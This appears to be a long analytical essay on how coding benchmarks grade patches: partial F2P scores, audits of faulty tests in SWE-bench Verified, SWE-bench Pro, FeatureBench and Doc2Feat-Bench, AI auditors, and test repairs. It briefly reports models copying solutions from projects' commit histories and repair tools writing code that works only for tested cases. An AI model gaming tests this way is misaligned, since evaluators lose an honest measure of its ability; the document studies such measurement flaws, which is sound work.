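A partial score gives credit for some of the tests. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, uses the example of a patch that makes seven of ten F2P tests pass. Its F2P fraction is 0.70, although the task is not resolved. FeatureBench's passed rate is the average of this fraction over all tasks. Doc2Feat-Bench has the same measure under the name of macro feature validation rate, and adds a micro rate that pools the tests of all tasks before dividing. For *N* tasks:

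- macro rate = (1/N) × Σ (F2P tests passed in task i / F2P tests in task i)
- micro rate = Σ (F2P tests passed in task i) / Σ (F2P tests in task i)

The macro rate gives each task equal weight. The micro rate gives each test equal weight, so tasks with more tests affect it more. If a model passes both fail-to-pass tests of one task and none of the 98 fail-to-pass tests of another, its macro rate is 50% and its micro rate is 2%.

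One task can distort the micro rate if many of its older tests became F2P only because their file could not load. On the full Doc2Feat-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 resolved more tasks than DeepSeek-V3 (14.83% against 11.83%) and had a higher macro rate (25.78% against 24.09%). However, its micro rate was lower (10.53% against 16.02%).

None of these rates includes P2P tests. For JSON export, patches A, C and D each have an F2P fraction of 1 and B has 0, so the passed rate is 75%, although only two of the four patches are correct. Partial scores therefore still contain the errors caused by tests that are too weak or too strict, and they also give full credit to a patch like D that breaks something else.

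Partial scores such as the F2P fraction are useful when a model resolves almost nothing. Lewis gave a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two versions of its harness, the program that selects the text the model sees and runs its commands. One version shortened old command results to save space and intervened when the model repeated itself. On 183 FeatureBench tasks, with little room for text, this version raised the average F2P fraction from 10.5% to 19.6% but the number of resolved tasks only from two to three. The resolved rate alone would have shown almost no effect. On 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where the model could finish more of the work, the fraction rose from 28% to 49% and the number of resolved tasks from 43 to 72.

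### Results on the two benchmarks

The best system in the original tests of Doc2Feat-Bench Verified was Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness. It resolved 37.72% of the tasks, with a macro rate of 50.45% and a micro rate of 10.96%. The same patches can look much better or worse depending on which of these numbers is quoted. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues resolved 39.47% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is two more tasks. Their system, RAIM, drafts five designs for each feature and picks one of the resulting patches. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

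For FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness passed an average of 43.29% of the fail-to-pass tests per task and resolved 11.0% of the 200 tasks. According to a footnote on the project's website, LiberCoders' *Feature-Oriented Agentic Coding Benchmark*, Claude Code may hand some of the work to other models. In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *CodeSpec* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 49.9% of the tests and resolved 28 tasks using their method, in which the model turns its design into checks that it can run while it writes the feature.

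Newer models appear on the leaderboard for the Lite set, a random sample of 30 FeatureBench tasks. When Zhou and colleagues updated it on 18 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 78.2% passed and 46.7% resolved. That update predates Claude Opus 5.

| Tasks | Model and harness | Resolved | Average F2P fraction, all tasks | Average F2P fraction, unresolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Feat-Bench Verified (114) | Qwen3-Coder-480B, OpenHands | 37.7% | 50.5% | 20% |
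| Doc2Feat-Bench Verified (114) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, RAIM | 39.5% | 52.1% | 21% |
| FeatureBench (200) | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.0% | 43.3% | 36% |
| FeatureBench (200) | GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 12.5% | 41.7% | 33% |
| FeatureBench (200) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CodeSpec | 14.0% | 49.9% | 42% |
| FeatureBench Lite (30) | Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 20.0% | 67.2% | 59% |
| FeatureBench Lite (30) | Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 46.7% | 78.2% | 59% |

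The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because a resolved task always has an F2P fraction of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code resolved 11% of the tasks, which contribute 11 percentage points to its 43.3% macro rate. The other 32.3 points come from the remaining 89% of tasks, where its patches passed an average of 36% of the F2P tests. On Doc2Feat-Bench, most of the macro rate comes from resolved tasks, and the unresolved patches passed only about a fifth of their F2P tests.

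Zhou and colleagues read the gap between passed and resolved rates on FeatureBench as a sign that models write plausible code that is far from solving the problem. Part of the gap exists because a task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test, and correct patches that failed a strict test may explain some more. But the average passed rate on unresolved tasks is 36%, which is too low for most of those patches to have failed only one or two tests.

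The two measures can also rank systems differently. On FeatureBench, GPT-5.1-Codex resolved three more of the 200 tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code but had a lower passed rate. Chance could easily produce a three-task difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a larger reversal on a subset of 100 tasks, but it probably comes from a misprint. They list CodeSpec with a passed rate of 55.0% and 17 resolved tasks, and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler harness, with 49.6% and 24. The 24 conflicts with their statement that CodeSpec resolved the most tasks on that subset, and Mini-SWE-Agent resolved only 25 of all 200 tasks.

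At scores as low as 11%, even rare false accepts matter. Suppose 5% of wrong patches pass and 20% of correct ones fail. The formula then puts the true success rate at 8%, and about two in five passing patches would be wrong. Both error rates are hypothetical, but they show that readers can infer little about the patches from a low score until someone has checked them.

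## Reviews of the tests by engineers and by AI auditors

Many wrong verdicts occur because a task's tests don't match its description, and an engineer can often find the mismatch by reading the two side by side. Some benchmark builders screen their tasks this way before release. Others have audited finished benchmarks after models kept failing the same tasks, and AI agents now do part of the reading. These reviews show how many tasks have faulty tests, but not the false-reject and false-accept rates, because a faulty test may misjudge many patches or almost none.

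### Screening tasks before release

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on whether the issue was too vague to be fair and whether the F2P tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 counted as severe. OpenAI kept the harshest of the three ratings, so one developer's severe rating was enough to remove a task.

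By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had a vague issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, which left about 540. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

The share of tasks whose tests drew an objection, 61.1%, would have been lower if one developer had reviewed each task instead of three. If each developer objected to the tests in 27% of tasks, independently of the others, at least one of the three would object in 1 − 0.73³ = 61% of tasks. Developers tend to object to the same tasks, so a single developer's rate was probably between 27% and 61%. OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably overzealous.

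The filter used to create SWE-bench Verified removed tasks that models seldom passed. GPT-4o in its best harness resolved 16% of SWE-bench but 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which implies that it resolved roughly 8% of the removed tasks. A severe rating therefore did not mean that no patch could pass. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the filter had not simply favoured easy tasks.

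The developers had no rating scale for tests that are too weak, only a box for comments. In OpenAI's own example of a good task, a function in the algebra library sympy crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the F2P test checks that the function now handles this expression. A developer gave the test a 0, the best rating, and commented that it would cover all possible solutions. No valid fix would fail the test, but a patch that handled only this one expression would also pass.

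Jiang and colleagues borrowed the procedure for feature tasks but asked whether the tests cover the feature that the documentation describes. They chose this question because they thought their identifier hints had already dealt with false rejections over names. They sampled 238 of their 634 tasks, with at most 35 from each project. Two of five annotators, each with at least three years of Python experience, rated each task, and the harsher rating counted.

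| Rating | What the tests do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover everything in the documentation change | 68 |
| 1 | Cover most of it but may miss special cases | 94 |
| 2 | Cover only a few special cases, or go far beyond the documentation | 64 |
| 3 | Look for something else | 9 |

Three more tasks have no rating because both annotators rejected them for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues removed the 73 tasks rated 2 or 3 and the 77 with unclear documentation; 44 tasks were in both groups. They also removed 18 tasks with other problems. The remaining 114, including some rated 1, became Doc2Feat-Bench Verified. The JSON export tests in the earlier example, which don't include a cell with a quotation mark, would probably have received a 1, so a patch like C can still pass in the human-checked subset.

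Two of the researchers then classified what was wrong with the 73 sets of tests. The three most common faults all make tests too weak:

- **Limited tests (30%).** The tests try the basic function and little else. In a task from the charting library seaborn, the added test draws one kind of chart and checks the order of the labels in its legend. It does not try other label settings or errors.
- **Adaptation-only tests (22%).** The developers only adjusted old tests to new names or import paths. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, the feature delays the check for optional software until a program needs the result. The tests import the result from its new location, but none of them examines when the check happens.
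- **Missing integration tests (16%).** The tests try a new component on its own and not in the places where the project uses it. In a task from scikit-learn, they check a new way of validating arguments on tiny made-up functions. The gold patch also changed the library's real models, which the tests never run.

The astropy task probably qualified for the benchmark because of the import problem described earlier, which can turn old tests into F2P tests.

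As a further check, Jiang and colleagues measured what percentage of the lines in each gold patch its F2P tests run. In the human-checked subset, the average is 84.9% and the median 94.6%. The tests therefore run most of the code in most features, but a test can run a line without checking what it does. Suppose that `quote_text`, the helper in the JSON export example, escapes quotation marks in a single line. The tests cover that line by running it on "pen" and "cup", but they would still pass if the line did nothing, because neither word contains a quotation mark.

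The subset is easier than the full benchmark, at least for small features. DeepSeek-R1 resolved 41% of single-file features in the subset and 25% in the full set. For multi-file features, it resolved 7.5% and 6.4%, respectively. Weak tests let wrong patches through, so removing them should, if anything, lower scores. The rise therefore probably comes from removing unclear documentation.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Jiang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for their annotators and cite 0.39 for SWE-bench Verified. Values around 0.4 usually count as moderate agreement. Two competent engineers often disagree about a task, which is the main reason for keeping the harsher rating.

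### An audit of the tasks that a model failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

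They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all 138, the tests were "narrow", meaning that they required details of the developers' implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were "wide", meaning that they checked for functions not requested in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults. Both narrow and wide tests are too strict in the sense used here.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue was a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, and their test file imports it by name. A model that adds type hints to the diagrams without this function therefore fails with an import error before any test in the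 file starts.

This is patch B in a real benchmark, and the task is effectively a feature request. The task passed two safeguards. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove every task whose tests use a name that the gold patch introduces, and none of the three developers who reviewed the task in 2024 gave it a severe rating. One severe rating was enough to remove a task, so all 82 faulty tasks must have passed three reviewers. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, a study of science benchmarks, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that benchmark creators fixate on their own solution and assume its unstated choices are obvious. A reviewer who has just read the gold patch could do the same.

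The wide test comes from sympy. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function missed the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a root when a is 17 × 17 and p is 17, but the function did not return it. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other reported problems, and it extended the function to non-prime values of p. SWE-bench uses only one of the three issues as the task description but keeps the tests for all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described error but failed the other tests.

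The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, so they are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. If the engineers' judgments are correct, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty.

The true figure is higher if any of the other 362 tasks, which nobody reviewed, are also faulty. Few of them can have tests that are too strict for the kind of patch o3 writes, since o3 solved them consistently. But weak tests make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with weak tests would be among these 362. The 16.4% therefore mainly reflects tests that are too strict and can't be used to estimate how common weak tests are.

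Models do not necessarily fail 16.4% of the tasks because of faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of project code memorized during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### An audit of SWE-bench Pro

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which include features and bug fixes. An automated filter compared each task's description with its tests and with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

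In one review, AI agents worked inside each project's repository, where they could run the tests, study models' failures and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and decided that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken. In the other review, five engineers read each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

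The reviewers looked for tests that are too strict or too weak, and for descriptions that are misleading or omit what the tests require. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. A reader can find an overly strict test by comparing it with the description, but finding a weak one requires thinking of a case that nobody wrote down.

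One misleading description concerns `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, a function that writes a table-of-contents entry as a line of text. The description's examples put one space before the first vertical bar, as in `" | Chapter 1 | 1"`, but the hidden test expects two. A model that follows the examples exactly fails, though it might have passed with a vaguer description. Deng and colleagues had people rewrite the descriptions to fit the tests, partly to prevent false rejects, but in this case the added detail caused one.

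The figures of 200 and 249 could be too low or too high. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there remain uncounted. But the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and they could read its analysis after forming a first opinion. Nobody can tell how often they would have called an ordinary task broken, because no unflagged tasks were mixed in.

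A model can pass some tasks even though they are broken. The best model resolved 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If the agents were right about the 200 broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those tasks probably had weak tests, which are easier to pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the detail that the tests required.

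Remembering is a particular concern because the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically to test models.

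### AI auditors compared with people

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied one AI auditor to 168 benchmarks. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness, reads a task's description, reference solution and tests, then judges whether most of five competent developers who saw only the description would write solutions that the tests accept. A fault is minor if the developers could find the expected solution only with deliberate work, such as searching the project's history, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough. Tests that accept trivially wrong solutions also count as a fault.

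Of 5,041 coding tasks from 24 benchmarks, the auditor found a major fault in 14.1% and nothing worse than a minor fault in another 14.2%. FEA-Bench, Doc2Feat-Bench and FeatureBench were not among the 24. Two of the benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed were, so the results can be compared:

| Benchmark | Found faulty by OpenAI | Major fault, AI auditor | Major or minor fault, AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
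| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | at least 82 (16.4%) | 21 (4.2%) | 57 (11.4%) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public (731 tasks) | 200 (27.4%) by agents, 249 (34.1%) by engineers | 85 (11.6%) | 227 (31.1%) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the auditor flagged only 57 tasks, so it must have missed at least 25 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. It flagged the pylint and sympy tasks as major without searching the web or reading OpenAI's post. On SWE-bench Pro, it flagged 227 tasks, which is close to OpenAI's figures, although the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

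Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, who knew where models had failed, the auditor saw only the task itself when it produced these figures. In a second mode, it also reads a record of a model's attempt and the test results. Across eight benchmarks, this extra information raised the share of tasks it flagged as having a major fault by 8.5 percentage points on average. Only about half of the tasks it flagged in the second mode had also been flagged as having a major fault in the first.

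People fully confirmed 92% of the 25 major faults they checked from the auditor's review of SWE-bench Verified with these records. They fully confirmed 73% of 56 major faults that the auditor had found in twelve benchmarks without records. Both figures measure false alarms. A small comparison measured missed faults using Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The auditor had found 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed.

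Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the flagged tasks. The top system's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed tasks with major faults, and to 90.8% when they also removed those with minor faults. With both groups removed, some systems lower on the list moved by eight places.

This rise is weak evidence of faulty tests, since removing any group of tasks that most models fail raises scores, even if those tasks are merely hard. The auditor had also seen which attempts failed. The researchers point out that it flagged many tasks that the model had passed, so it was not simply labelling failures as faults. However, it may still look harder for a fault after a failure.

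Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be more convincing if the auditors chose the subset without knowing which tasks the models had failed.

A comparison with human judgments is only as reliable as those judgments. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (*Longtail-SWE*, 2026) tested that reliability while building a benchmark of 202 tasks in thirteen less common programming languages. They label 67.3% of the tasks as core features, so their findings bear more directly on feature addition than those from SWE-bench. To check their AI judges, they had two engineers independently review 65 tasks from various stages of the work.

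One engineer found faults in 44 tasks and the other in 41, yet they gave the same verdict on only 40 of the 65, or 62%. Two people who flagged that many tasks at random would agree on about 55%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

κ = (0.615 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) = 0.15

The engineers then discussed the 25 tasks they disagreed on and concluded that 21 were faulty, usually because one of them had noticed something the other had missed. They ended with 51 faulty tasks and 14 sound ones. One engineer had therefore missed at least 7 of the faulty tasks, and the other at least 10. Most of the disagreement came from oversight rather than different standards, which supports counting a task as faulty when only one reader objects. It also suggests that a review with few readers will miss faults.

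Three AI models judged each task, and a task passed only if all three accepted it. They rejected 49 of the 51 faulty tasks, but also 7 of the 14 sound ones. The rejection rate for sound tasks is very uncertain because there were only 14 of them. Even so, the number of rejected tasks is not a reliable count of faulty ones.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues had one of the three judges review 364 tasks from an older automated pipeline, and it reported at least one fault in 90.1% of them. It reported tests that required undocumented names or exact outputs in 82.4% of the tasks and tests that left gaps in 88.7%. If this judge, like the three together, flagged 96.1% of faulty tasks and 50% of sound ones, the true share *q* of faulty tasks would satisfy 0.961*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.901, which gives about 87%. One judge's rates are probably different, but false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the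 90.1%.

The AI auditor's 4.2% for major faults in SWE-bench Verified and this judge's 90.1% come from different tasks and very different definitions of a fault. The definitions explain more of the gap, because a determined reader can find an untested case in almost any set of tests, and a judge that rejects a task for this will reject nearly all of them.

### Repairing tests instead of dropping tasks

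A benchmark builder who finds a faulty test can drop the task, but this is a significant loss when tasks are scarce. Dobrovolskii and colleagues began with 3,261 candidate tasks, and an AI model judged that in 43% of them the tests required names, inputs or values that the issue did not give. Keeping only the candidates that seemed sound from the start would have left 68 of the final 202 tasks. Screening can also change what a benchmark measures, because tasks with clear descriptions and unambiguous tests tend to involve small code changes.

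They therefore repaired the tasks in a loop:

1. An AI solver attempts the task.
2. A judge reads the attempt and its test results alongside the description, the gold patch and the tests. It decides whether the solver made a mistake or the task has a fault.
3. If the task is at fault, another model revises the tests or adds clarifications at the end of the description. It may not change the gold patch.
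4. A script repeats the usual two runs, without and with the gold patch, to confirm that the revised tests still include at least one F2P test and that the gold patch passes.
5. The loop repeats until each of the three judges has accepted the task.

For the 237 tasks that were also hard enough for the benchmark, this took an average of 4.2 rounds and a maximum of 14. Eight model configurations then attempted each task three times. People and AI models used the resulting 5,688 attempts to look for remaining faults and made further repairs. They dropped 35 tasks that they could not repair without changing what the task asked for.

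Some repairs made the tests less strict. The issue for one task in an Erlang project was a request to make a description field accept text in the format used by Elixir, a related language. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that accepted the new format and left the old one unchanged. All three failed because the tests also required the program to convert old-format text to the new format, as the gold patch happened to do. The repaired tests check only that old-format text still works, and the same three patches pass.

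Other repairs made the tests stricter. A task from the Cardano ledger, the record-keeping software of a cryptocurrency, required removing one kind of declaration from many parts of the code. One of Claude's patches left five of these declarations in place. It passed the original tests, which covered only a few of those parts. The repaired tests cover many more, and the patch fails exactly five of their 74 checks.

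A few tasks needed changes only to the description. One, described in a 68-word issue, was to add a way to merge statistical summaries. The tests also covered which value wins when two summaries overlap, how to handle missing entries, when to give a warning, and how to merge three or more summaries. The repaired description is 401 words long. Like the rewritten descriptions in SWE-bench Pro, it is fairer to the model but leaves less for it to work out.

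Reading a test shows that it could reject a correct patch, but finding out how often it does requires running patches. Dobrovolskii and colleagues did this for the 63 tasks whose descriptions had stayed the same, running three of Claude's patches for each task on both the original and the repaired tests. Of these patches, 29.1% passed the original tests and 67.2% passed the repaired ones.

If the repaired tests are right, the true success rate is 67.2%, while the original score was 29.1%. By the earlier formula for the score, the false-reject rate, which is the share of correct patches that failed the original tests, was then at least 1 − 0.291/0.672, or 57%. False accepts would make this rate higher, because some of the patches that originally passed would be wrong.

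This estimate does not apply to other benchmarks, because Dobrovolskii and colleagues deliberately kept candidates whose tests seemed too strict. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were filtered to remove such candidates. The repaired tests may also contain errors, and the paper says that measuring their error rate would take an independent audit.

Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models that helped refine the tests after the evaluation, so the refined tests may favor its patches. Results from Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model, provide a partial check for this bias because it helped select tasks by difficulty but did not repair them. On the same 63 tasks, the share of its patches that passed rose from 15.2% with the original tests to 31.0% with the refined tests. By the same calculation, the original tests had rejected at least 51% of its correct patches.

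## Experiments that change what the model is told

Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired their tests and reran old patches on them, leaving the task descriptions unchanged. Other researchers have kept the tests and the model fixed and changed how much detail the task description includes. If correct patches fail mainly because the tests require names and details that the description omits, scores should rise once the description includes them. These experiments don't require anyone to judge patches by hand, but scores can also rise for other reasons.

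### SWE-bench Pro without its requirements

Deng and colleagues ran two models with the full SWE-bench Pro description and then with the problem statement alone, without the list of requirements or the interface.

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% | 64% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to false rejects. They argue that models given less guidance submit more varied solutions, particularly for features, while the tests still accept only a narrow set. They had also intended the problem statement to be enough to build a solution from.

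However, they removed the requirements and the interface together and report only the scores, so the experiment can't separate missing names from missing behaviour. Their own example of a task shows how much else the extra text contains. The feature is for Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. Its import program should look up a book in Google Books when Amazon has no data on it. Some of the requirements are listed here with the probable effect of leaving them out, assuming that the tests check the behaviour in question:

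| Detail in the requirements | Probable effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| The new function has the name `stage_from_google_books` | A correct patch fails because it uses another name |
| The program tries Google Books only if the request sets two particular options | A patch that always tries Google Books fails, although the problem statement allows it |
| New source records join the existing ones and do not replace them | A careless model deletes data, and its patch deserves to fail |
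| The function stores its results with the existing `Batch.add_items` | The model has to find this code itself or write its own |

Only the first two rows describe false rejects. The third detail warns the model about a real mistake, and the fourth saves it work.

Saving work mattered in this experiment because each run was limited to 50 steps and two dollars. For its main results, the paper lists the same step limit but no spending limit, and GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of those tasks with the full description. The spending limit thus seems to have lowered GPT-5's score by about 16 percentage points, nearly as much as the 17.5 points it lost with the shorter description. Under the tight limit, 394 of its 541 failed runs with the full description ended without a patch to test. A model that must also search for the right files will probably run out of money more often. Some of the drop with the shorter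 description could come from such unfinished runs, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many there were.

### Documentation on top of signatures

FEA-Bench also has two levels of detail, but both include the signatures of the new code. The brief hints contain only these signatures, while the detailed hints add the developers' documentation and their changes to non-Python files, which often describe the feature. Comparing the two therefore measures how much an explanation helps when the model already knows the names.

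Li and colleagues found that detailed hints add little over brief ones. When they also gave DeepSeek-R1 every file that the gold patch edits, it resolved 8.35% of the 1,401 tasks with brief hints and 9.92% with detailed ones, a difference of 22 tasks. When a text search chose most of the files instead, it resolved 9.85% with brief hints and 10.49% with detailed ones.

On an easier subset of 200 tasks, scores were sometimes lower with the extra text. Given the files to edit, DeepSeek-R1 resolved 29 tasks with either brief or detailed hints, while OpenAI's o1 resolved 25 with brief hints and 20 with detailed ones. Li and colleagues suspect that their prompt structured the documentation poorly. More information about a feature evidently does not always help a model, at least one that has to write its whole answer in a single attempt, as these models did.

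Supplying the names was far from enough for these models, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed about nine tasks in ten. Many of those failures were unrelated to the tests. Even with the detailed hints and the right files, about 27% of its answers could not be applied to the repository. The results can't show how many correct patches would fail if the model didn't know the names.

### Feature tasks without an interface

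In FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues removed the function signatures and the instructions for calling the code from the descriptions of the 30 Lite tasks. Gemini 3 Pro then resolved one task instead of three, and GPT-5.1-Codex resolved five instead of six. This is the most direct test of missing names that uses only feature tasks, but it is far too small to measure an effect.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that a difference of one task means little here. A senior engineer revised the automatically written descriptions of the same 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved five tasks with the original descriptions and six with the revised ones, while Gemini 3 Pro resolved three with each. Zhou and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the original descriptions were already sound. Yet GPT-5.1-Codex's gain of one task was as large as the drop they call a marked decline when they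 removed the interface.

Zhou and colleagues also explain that decline differently from Deng and colleagues. They think a clear interface helps the model reason about the feature and write the code. But false rejects would produce the same fall in scores, and Zhou and colleagues themselves warn elsewhere in the paper that valid solutions may not fit the interface the tests expect.

In the final experiment, the models could see the tests. Gemini 3 Pro resolved 18 of the 30 tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 19. Visible tests show every name and exact output that the grading requires. They also let a model find its own bugs, or write code that works only for the tested cases, as the early repair tools did. The gain of 13 to 15 tasks therefore doesn't measure false rejects. Each model still failed more than a third of the tasks, so hidden details were not the only obstacle.

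Doc2Feat-Bench would allow a cleaner experiment. Its identifier hints are optional, but Jiang and colleagues don't compare scores with and without them in their paper. Tasks that need no hints would serve as a control, since their descriptions are the same in both versions and their scores should differ only by chance. If adding the hints raised scores only on the other tasks, that would show that the names mattered. The hints also don't describe behaviour or include documentation, so they reveal much less of the design than the requirements in SWE-bench Pro do.

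### What a higher score can mean

The earlier formula for the score shows why two scores can't settle the matter. Suppose for simplicity that no wrong patch passes. The score is then *c*(1 − *r*), the true success rate times the share of correct patches that the tests accept. GPT-5's 8.4% on the short descriptions fits any of these cases:

| Correct patches (*c*) | Correct patches rejected (*r*) | Score |
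|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 68% | 8.4% |
| 15.0% | 44% | 8.4% |
| 8.4% | 0% | 8.4% |

In the top row, the model builds as many features as its score with the full description suggests, and the tests reject two thirds of them. In the bottom row, the tests reject none of the features, and the full description helps the model build three times as many.

Extra detail can also let incorrect patches pass. Suppose patch C, which produces invalid JSON when a cell contains a quotation mark, had named its function `export_json`. It would have failed both JSON tests, but only because of the name. Once the description supplies the name `to_json`, the patch passes with the same fault, so the score rises even though the model's code is no better.

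Adding the requirements also changes which patches count as correct. A patch that always tries Google Books satisfies the Open Library problem statement but violates the full list of requirements. The requirements enlarge P, the behaviour the description requires, so that it covers more of T, the behaviour the tests check. This makes the grading fairer, but the model no longer has to decide when the program should use Google Books.

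The most direct way to separate these explanations is to go back to the patches that models wrote from the short description. For patch B, the correct one with the name `export_json`, a researcher could add one line to the module:

```python
to_json = export_json
```

If the patch now passes all the tests, it had failed only because of the name. Someone would still have to check that the patch is correct, because patch C with the wrong name would also pass after the same repair. If the patch still fails, it is either wrong or missing some other detail, and a person has to read the failed test to find out which. The repair doesn't help the model with its design, because the model has already finished.

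Researchers could also tell the model true details that no test checks, such as the name of the developers' helper function, `quote_text`. These details can't prevent a false reject, so if they raise the score, the model must have benefited from seeing part of the design. If only the tested names raise the score, the increase more likely comes from preventing false rejects, although a function's name can also suggest how to write the function.

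The test repairs by Dobrovolskii and colleagues also rule out design help, because patches that already exist cannot benefit from it. The large rise in passing patches after the repairs is therefore better evidence of false rejects than any of the experiments with descriptions, although the size of the rise applies only to their tasks.

### Requirements that no test checks

Untested details seem to be common in SWE-bench Pro's requirements. An independent auditor who reviewed 100 randomly chosen tasks reported in February 2026 that the requirements often went well beyond what a model needed to pass the tests and included details of the developers' implementation that no test checked. This weakens Deng and colleagues' explanation of their experiment, because removing the requirements also removed guidance unrelated to false rejects.

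The most common fault in the tests was that they were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still supply an email address. The auditor guessed that the developers had only adjusted old tests to fit a function's new inputs. In such a task, the model can learn nearly everything the tests check from the interface. A patch could pass by accepting the new inputs, even if it still required an email address.

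The auditor relied on Claude to analyze the tasks, and AI judges can report too many gaps in tests, as Dobrovolskii and colleagues found with theirs. OpenAI later recorded weak tests as the main fault in less than a tenth of the benchmark's tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers saw only flagged tasks, whereas a random sample also includes tasks that models pass easily, which are more likely to have weak tests.

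One of the auditor's examples is easy to verify without trusting Claude. Flipt is a program for switching software features on and off for selected users, and its rules can check whether a value is absent from a list. The developers first wrote this check so that it behaved like the check for presence, and later corrected it. The SWE-bench Pro task uses the tests from before the correction. One test checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The answer should be true, but the test requires false.

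The usual two runs could not catch this error because the gold patch contains it too. A patch passes only if it reproduces the developers' mistake, so a more detailed description would not make the task fair unless it told the model to make that mistake.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model can also learn an unstated detail during training. SWE-bench Verified includes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which lets a set of forms change existing records without creating new ones. The task description doesn't ask for a parameter with this name. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django added the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information from the release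 notes.

For this model, training had done the job of an identifier hint. A model that had never seen Django 4.1 could build an equally good option under another name and fail. Strict tests therefore reward having seen the solution, even if two models are equally good at programming. Suppose that both write correct code for 60% of tasks, and that a fifth of all tasks require an unstated name. If one model remembers all these names and the other guesses one in ten, and no wrong patch passes, their scores are:

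- with the names remembered: 0.60 × 1 = 60%
- with the names guessed: 0.60 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 49%

The 11-point gap would disappear if the description supplied the names or the tests stopped requiring them.

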